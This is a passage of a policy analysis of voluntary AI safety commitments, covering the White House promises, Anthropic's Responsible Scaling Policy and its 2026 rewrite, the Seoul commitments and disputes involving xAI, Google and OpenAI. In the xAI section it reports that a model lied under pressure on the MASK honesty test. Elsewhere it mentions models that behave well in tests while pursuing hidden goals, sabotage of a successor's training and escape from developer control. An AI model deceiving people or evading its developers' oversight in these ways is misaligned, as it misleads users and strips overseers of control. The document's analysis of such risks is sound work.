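7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
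8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the promises are specific. The third, for example, limits access to the model weights to staff whose jobs require it. But the seventh includes "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", and doesn't specify what would count as doing either.

The promises about particular models were also narrow in scope. In July they covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes this focus on the frontier as a notable feature of the announcement. A company could release a new model as capable as GPT-4 without testing whether it helped people build weapons, and still keep its promise. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the promises apply instead to any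 model more powerful than the company's own best. That brought in companies behind the frontier but still left out every model already on sale. The September text is also softer in places, requiring companies to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

Tim Fist, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), thought there should probably be limits on how widely a developer could distribute a model that threatened national security. The companies had promised to protect unreleased model weights but had not promised to withhold any from release.

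The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to lapse once regulation covered the same issues. The White House created no body to check compliance in the meantime, and only the sixth promise required companies to tell the public much about what they had done.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

On 19 September 2023, two months after the White House announcement, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, Anthropic tried to say in advance which test results would make it stop, whereas the White House promises mostly listed good practices.

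Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It concerned catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but its information was either too unreliable to help an attacker or no more useful than a search engine's. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50 percent on tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

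Each level required its own safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it had to show that world-class experts could not get the model to help with a catastrophe after trying for at least dozens of hours on each subject.

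Anthropic had committed to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Its statement to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic built a margin into its testing so that it could detect danger before a model became dangerous. It promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would have been needed to train the model with unchanged methods. It aimed to set the warning signs so that they would appear at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the warning sign should appear at 10. If the model just misses it at 9.9 units, the next test comes at 39.6, still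 short of 60. However, the margin works only if the tests detect what a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged that no test could yet put a firm upper limit on a model's capabilities.

If a test produced a warning sign, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one and resume training, so the pause could be short. Its board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. These were real checks, but all of them were internal to Anthropic.

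Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. It refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, because that could start a "race to the bottom". In a footnote, it wrote that even if a competitor's model posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too.

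### What supporters and critics expected

In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and start a "race to the top". Under such policies, a company would have to solve the safety problems before training a more powerful model, so competition would push it to solve them faster. Anthropic also called the policy its "current best guess" and expected to revise it quickly.

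METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had developed the general idea and advised Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* made a broader case for such policies. It argued that people who feared AI and people who thought the fears premature could both support one, because development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities. The policy would also make a developer decide which protections it needed, and by when. Governments could later copy methods that companies had already tried and hire the people who had used them.

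METR, which invented the safety framework, agreed almost from the start with the main criticism of voluntary commitments. It wrote, "We expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and added that it did not intend responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a substitute for regulation. It revised this passage on 26 October 2023, a month after first publishing the page, because readers feared that people would take the earlier wording to mean the opposite.

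METR also foresaw that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its own limits if others posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, which few companies would want to do. Even so, the clause was considerably more permissive than Anthropic's emergency clause.

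Critics thought the frameworks might do harm. Siméon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, argued in October 2023 that they left out basic parts of risk management, such as stating what probability of disaster a company would accept. Campos worried that the frameworks would mislead governments into thinking companies had the risk under control. Both sides doubted that promises would be enough, so they disagreed mainly about whether the promises would help or delay regulation.

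METR's most testable forecast was that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI adopted its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, both before any law required them to.

### Seoul: sixteen companies promise a framework

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the big American developers, the signatories included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China.

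In AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do to stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, a promise similar to Anthropic's earlier pause commitment.

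But each company would choose its own thresholds, decide whether a model had crossed them and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Governments and other "trusted actors" would have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking their work.

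Many who praised the agreement expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the agreement helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

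Most of the signatories published a framework. In a survey it updated in March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. More companies had joined the agreement by then, but ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, if xAI's draft counts. The list did not include Mistral or Zhipu. Having a publicly checkable deadline probably helped, since many of the frameworks appeared in the last weeks before the French summit. But publishing a framework is much easier than following it, and part of what the companies promised in Seoul was to write further commitments.

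### Scoring the White House promises

The first detailed count of compliance covered the older White House promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They scored all sixteen signatories on each indicator, for a total of 480 judgments.

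The researchers used only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, leaving out news reports and leaks. They read company documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two researchers scored every case separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and they agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had also had the least time, having signed only five months before the cutoff. The results differed just as much from one promise to another:

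| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 1, by default |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 14, many by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | 0 |

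A company received points "by default" when a promise did not apply to it. Anthropic, for instance, received all four points for marking sound and images because its models did not produce them. Among the eight companies whose models did, the average was 84 percent, still the best result for any promise. Several of these companies had joined an industry project on labeling digital content, which gave them a common technical standard.

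Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which does not develop frontier models and received full marks by default in one calculation and zero in the other. Either way, ten companies that the promise did apply to scored zero. This is the most worrying finding for catastrophic risk, because someone who steals the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

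### How one indicator works

As part of the promise on model weights, companies agreed to set up "a robust insider threat detection program" to detect employees who try to steal a model or help someone else do it. Wang and colleagues made this one indicator, which a company passed if its own documents showed that it ran such a program for its AI models or services.

Anthropic passed because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk program among its security standards. OpenAI failed, with the explanation "No evidence found", but the entry cites a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", so OpenAI may well have been building a program it had not described publicly. Nvidia sells tools for detecting insider threats but failed because it did not clearly state that it used them to protect its own models. Palantir passed by default, so Anthropic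 was the only one of the sixteen companies to earn the point.

Other companies may also watch for insiders. A company that kept an excellent program secret would score zero, and it might have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed description could help a thief. Anthropic's pass is weak evidence too. The researchers could not check whether its program worked, and in the first version of the policy, the passage about insiders is itself a promise, in nearly the same words as the one the company had made to the White House.

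Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first of these limits, noting that the companies had not promised to publish most of this information and that some silence about security is reasonable. But they point out that for every indicator on model weights, at least one company had published something. A company that discloses nothing may have kept its promise, but it gives outsiders no reason to rely on that promise.

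Secrecy is a poor excuse for a lack of evidence on some promises. A scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, for example, can work only if outsiders know about it, yet there was no sign that eight of the companies had one for their AI systems. But the rubric was too harsh on this promise. The companies had promised either to set up a reward scheme for flaws in AI or to add AI to an existing scheme. The rubric treated these as two separate indicators, so Amazon, Google and Meta received only half marks for doing one of them. By the promise's actual wording, half of the signatories had kept it.

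Elsewhere, the researchers scored generously, giving credit for a useful step even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

### Did the promises change anything?

Some companies' accounts of their compliance differed from their marks. Meta has said it fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its program for rewarding people who report security flaws, but it had not specified that the program covered AI. Both companies were judging their own compliance with a vague text, and nobody had the authority to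 overrule them.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did much better than the eight that joined in September. The Forum's members also had the largest safety teams and the most relevant models, so their scores don't show that membership made them more careful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories did better because the promises were a better fit for their existing business.

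More seriously, the study has no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox's work on Responsible Care. Almost every leading American developer signed the White House commitments, and nobody scored the companies before they signed. All sixteen companies describe what their models can do, for example, but they would do that anyway to attract customers. The scores are a useful measure of how much companies were willing to document, but they cannot show how much of it happened because of the promise.

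The study still supports a modest case for voluntary commitments. Well over a year after making their promises, and with no law forcing them, the leading developers could point to public evidence that they had kept most of them. Where they fell short, the promise was often vaguely worded or the company had little to gain from disclosure. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend more precise promises, written for each type of company, and a public report after six months on what the company has done.

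### xAI's honesty threshold

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul allowed a stricter check. Once a company has published a numerical threshold, anyone can compare it with the next model's test results.

xAI released a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the summit, and promised an updated version within three months. It took six. xAI (2025) finally published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August. The framework contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

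MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one case, the model is asked directly whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. It is then told to act as the zoo's marketing assistant and answer the same question from an eager tourist. If it answers no when asked directly but tells the tourist yes, it has lied. xAI calculated the share of all questions on which the model held a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it.

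Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a new programming model. The model had lied on 71.9 percent of the questions, above the limit of 50 percent, and xAI released it anyway. The company deserves some credit for reporting the figure, but it did not mention that the figure exceeded the limit.

xAI explained that it had designed the model for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was less capable than its existing Grok 4 in every dangerous field that it had tested. These are reasonable arguments about risk. But xAI also acknowledged that customers could use the model for general conversation, and the threshold made no exception for programming models.

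xAI has a better defense in the framework's closing section, which allowed that the expected benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks that a particular test had revealed. Its example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders. Selling a programming tool to the public is quite different, but the wording is broad enough to cover both. On this reading, xAI did not break its policy, but the policy was so flexible that the threshold barely constrained the company.

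The watchdog that spotted the problem had already criticized the framework for other reasons. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the most serious danger, a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing goals of its own, and that a limit of 50 percent would be far too lax even for a good test. It also reports that a week after xAI described its new safeguards, Grok 4 still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, though it soon stopped. xAI had not replied to the criticism when AI Lab Watch republished it.

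Breaking a weak threshold probably did little direct harm, but the breach is informative because obeying the threshold would have been easy. xAI could have retrained the model, delayed it for a few weeks or openly announced an exception. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports that xAI's next general model, Grok 4 Fast, scored 47 percent, just inside the limit. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same model scored 63 percent.

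The case also became an argument for legislation. The Information (2025) reported the case just after California passed a law requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. By 31 December, xAI (2025) had issued a new framework, which it said complied with that law.

### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, and the first version contained few details. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such a report for every significant new release within scope, and in Seoul it had promised to be open with the public about how it assessed risks.

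Google replied that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the full documentation when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google answered that it was honoring its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

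Neither set of promises gives a deadline for these reports or defines a public release, so a breach is hard to prove. But the public was already using the model, and for three weeks had to take Google's word that it was safe. A report published after release also gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. If the promise had required publication on the day of release, the delay would clearly have been a breach.

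### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI revised its safety commitment before it had any need to break it. The new version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said that before making any adjustment, it would confirm that the risk had really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The Seoul commitments permitted this, since they allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the change in public.

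In 2023, Anthropic ruled out using competitors' behavior to justify weaker safeguards. When it revised its policy in October 2024, however, it added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without protecting its own model. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The footnote resembled the escape clause that METR had suggested a year earlier.

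There is a sound argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, blocking the same help in another achieves little and annoys legitimate users. The argument is weaker for other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, because a second model that might escape adds to the risk from the first.

A developer that includes such a clause is being honest that it may follow a careless rival, but it also gives other developers less of the assurance they would need before pausing themselves. OpenAI's conditions limit this loss of assurance, although OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

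### Anthropic keeps a promise

The strongest evidence for defenders of voluntary commitments came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards it had first described in 2023. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, before establishing that the model required them.

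Anthropic added filters that monitor conversations for help with such weapons, although the filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from scientists. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, to make them harder to steal. No law required these measures, and a less careful company could easily have used the ambiguous test results as an excuse to wait. In this case, a written threshold seems to have worked as its designers hoped, giving the company a reason to prepare safeguards before it was certain that it needed them.

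But on 14 May, eight days before the release, a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with continuing access to the systems that process model weights. The change may have been realistic, because a determined employee who works with the weights every day is very hard to stop. Still, Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the change was wise or merely convenient.

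In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, the next level of danger, before it trained any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that commitment too in a later revision.

The release of Claude Opus 4 therefore shows that a developer will sometimes accept a real burden to keep a voluntary promise. It does not show what a developer would do if its safeguards were not ready and a competitor was about to take the lead, because Anthropic had its filters working in time and never had to choose between its policy and its release date. Anthropic removed the pause commitment the following February.

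## January to August 2026: safety frameworks disputed and rewritten

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The company published its reasons, and Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, published a longer and franker account. The two accounts show unusually clearly how a company that took a risk seriously gave up its main promise about it.

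### What the old policy required

Version 2.2 of the policy had been in force since May 2025. In it, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company set four thresholds, two for weapons and two for automated AI research:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would need |
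|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft by criminals or terrorists |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately funded state weapons program | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of a junior, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risk from a model with goals of its own was acceptable |
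| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by states |

The last threshold had a number attached. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, developers had increased the computing power behind the best models 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms had added the equivalent of a further 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another 3-fold:

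4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

AI would cross the threshold if it squeezed two such years into one, which means growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the first thresholds unless it could show that the model was well below them. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

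In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one field it had not designed its tests to give the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It judged, plausibly, that none of this had put anyone at much risk. But it responded mostly by changing the rules, extending the time allowed between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

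### How the escape clause grew

In October 2024 Anthropic had widened its escape clause beyond extreme emergencies to cases where a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, points out that this change already made all the commitments conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 went further by reversing the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with more modest ones and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic made three commitments of this kind:

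- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

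A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of progress into one, and Anthropic has not promised to delay less powerful models.

Such promises suit sincere rivals who would each hold back if they trusted the others to, and they improve on a clause that only lets a company do less. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. The second commitment also stops applying if a single competitor is careless. If Anthropic and two competitors were within a few months of each other and one competitor had weak safeguards, outsiders would most want somebody to slow down, but neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be careful.

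### What Anthropic kept and what it added

GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The changes concern more dangerous models that it had yet to build:

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
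| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model and pause training | Delay only in the two situations above |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement at the highest threshold | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's work | A written case that the risk is acceptable | No threshold at this level |
| Public account of risk | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when releasing a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
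| Future plans | Safeguards for each threshold | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are demanding. For instance, once AI can greatly speed up research, the company thinks a developer should be able to show that even its chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them on its own.

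It also changed the list of dangers. It added sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily, such as a model secretly influencing how its successor is trained. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons, along with cyberattacks, which the old policy had kept under review without a formal threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not explain the removals.

The roadmap's goals include keeping complete records of Anthropic's AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by staff or models. Anthropic promises to report openly on whether it meets its goals, and to try not to weaken them just because it is failing to meet them. By 2 April, it had completed two of the goals by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and the company has since replaced it with more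 detailed ones.

The Risk Reports are the most substantial addition. They cover every public model and any internal model that poses significant further risks, and Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. The company may argue that going ahead adds little to the risk other developers already create. If a report relies heavily on that argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, and the company must describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

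Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The reviewer cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and is free to publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These terms are better than those given to most of the hired inspectors in earlier sections. But the reviewer may receive the report up to a week after the board does and then has 30 days to comment, so the company could make its decision before the reviewer comments. Anthropic says it is working to have the review finished earlier.

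### Two explanations for one decision

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says that "this situation has not yet arisen", but that it looks likely enough to prepare for.

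In its announcement, Anthropic explained more fully what had gone wrong. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, and that it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

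Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the highest safeguards looked unattainable for one company. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, which would have drawn less attention. It decided that this would betray the spirit of the policy, and it deserves credit for that decision.

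In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gives different reasons for the rewrite than the official text, which cites a collective action problem. He doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and thinks some companies not far behind Anthropic would treat a pause by the company as an opportunity. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and sees it mainly as a correction of design flaws. He denies that it was a response to dangerous models or to a sudden loss of hope in regulation.

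Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If uncertainty about its rivals keeps Anthropic from pausing, verification and joint agreements could make a pause possible again. They would not help against a rival that intends to go ahead whatever Anthropic does; only a law or some other outside force could stop that rival. Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, say that if the official argument is right and the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for strong regulation than it has been.

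### Pressure on the people who judge the risk

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require the company to then protect its models from state hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

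Declaring that a model had crossed one of those lines could therefore have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He adds that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

The first half of this testimony is more persuasive than the second. An employee has little reason to invent pressure that makes his company's risk assessments look less trustworthy. But he is a poor judge of whether he and his colleagues resisted the pressure, because people may not notice how this kind of pressure affects them.

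On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, since the company already had ASL-3 security and would mainly have had to write a case about the model's goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so there is no sign that it was avoiding a burdensome requirement. Still, Anthropic made this subjective judgment alone, and outsiders would have had difficulty detecting an error.

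Karnofsky's solution is to stop a finding of danger from triggering a pause, so that staff can describe the danger honestly. That may well produce better reports, but the finding has no automatic consequence. Another solution is to keep the consequence and have someone independent of the company make the finding. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more pollution once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Version 3.0 moves only a little in this direction, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable.

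### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be much easier to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons if the company had never had its old policy. Researchers built better filters largely because the policy created a need for them. Other teams then had to fit the filters into the company's products, keep their cost down, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models used them too. Many of these people had other priorities, but they cooperated because the goal was public and the company's leaders backed it.

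The results for security were more mixed. Some staff thought the ASL-3 standard required protection even against technical employees with authorized access to the model weights, while others thought it required much less. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available. He suspects Anthropic would have met the looser one even without its most prominent new measure, limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from duller, more general security work.

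He concludes that a public goal works best if it is ambitious but achievable. This fits the record in other industries, where companies kept promises that were moderately expensive and struggled to keep those that threatened the business. It is also a serious limitation, because a company that wants to keep up with its rivals may be unable to achieve the safeguards a dangerous model needs.

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and says he never expected them to cause a substantial voluntary pause. He now writes that he does not believe any frontier developer would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. He also agrees with the message that regulators might take from the rewrite: "We can't leave this up to the companies".

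### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the company still broke important promises, because its employees had encouraged people to rely on them.

The best evidence is an online exchange about the original policy. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. Protection against such hackers is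 one of the requirements Anthropic has now turned into a recommendation to the industry.

After the rewrite, Hubinger replied that he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Those are different claims, but a reader who had just been criticized for doubting the commitment would probably have missed the difference. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

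Even so, most of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the promise whatever the consequences. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Thezvi credits the company for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later, and has promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

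thezvi also objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first, whereas the old clause applied only if a rival had crossed one or was about to. This is largely right, although it leaves out the promise to delay if the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

Both sides have a case based on the policy's text alone. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, which required its board's approval. But the previous version had introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would have guessed that a revision could remove that commitment. The people who lost most were those who had relied on it, for instance in deciding whether to support the company.

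It is quite possible that people at Anthropic made the promise in good faith, came to believe it was a mistake, and told the public so. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Their honesty gave outsiders earlier warning and a fuller explanation than they would otherwise have had, but it did not give them the protection they had been promised, which Anthropic withdrew before the situation it feared had arisen.

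### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it as they studied it. In their GovAI analysis, they consider three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and honor it, which by its own reasoning would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause later, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else in return. They prefer the third option, and think that the roadmap and the Risk Reports add real value. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

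But they believe that dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause draws scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas one that admits in a report that the risk is too high, but defends the release, would cause much less alarm. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. It could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

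The comparison depends on there being only three options, but Anthropic could also have kept the commitment and let an independent body decide when it applied and when to release the company from it. This would not have solved the problem of careless rivals, but it would have dealt with the temptation that makes the second option unattractive.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments but not its new reports. Many developers had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so if Anthropic called its earlier promises unrealistic, others might weaken theirs too, particularly any promises to pause.

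### Four more versions by July

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months. Some changes gave other people more say, and one reduced the information staff receive.

In its first amendment, version 3.1 on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It had always had this freedom, and the amendment did not commit it to pausing. The more important version 3.2, on 29 April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Management therefore no longer makes the final decision on who checks its work, although the Trust is part of the company's own governance. Version 3.3, on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports.

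Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. When Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports, it promised to show the complete text to all staff with regular clearance, and described this as a safeguard because those readers could object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show the complete text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing, which is sensible. Many people could still object, but the company now has more control over who they are. In the same version, Anthropic promised to disclose whenever it had redacted a public report.

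The threshold for automated research was especially hard to define. Anthropic had first set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. In April it explained that this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, not doubling the output of its researchers. In July it considered a case where AI tools double the pace of progress but only restore it to its former level, because without them it would have fallen by half. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue.

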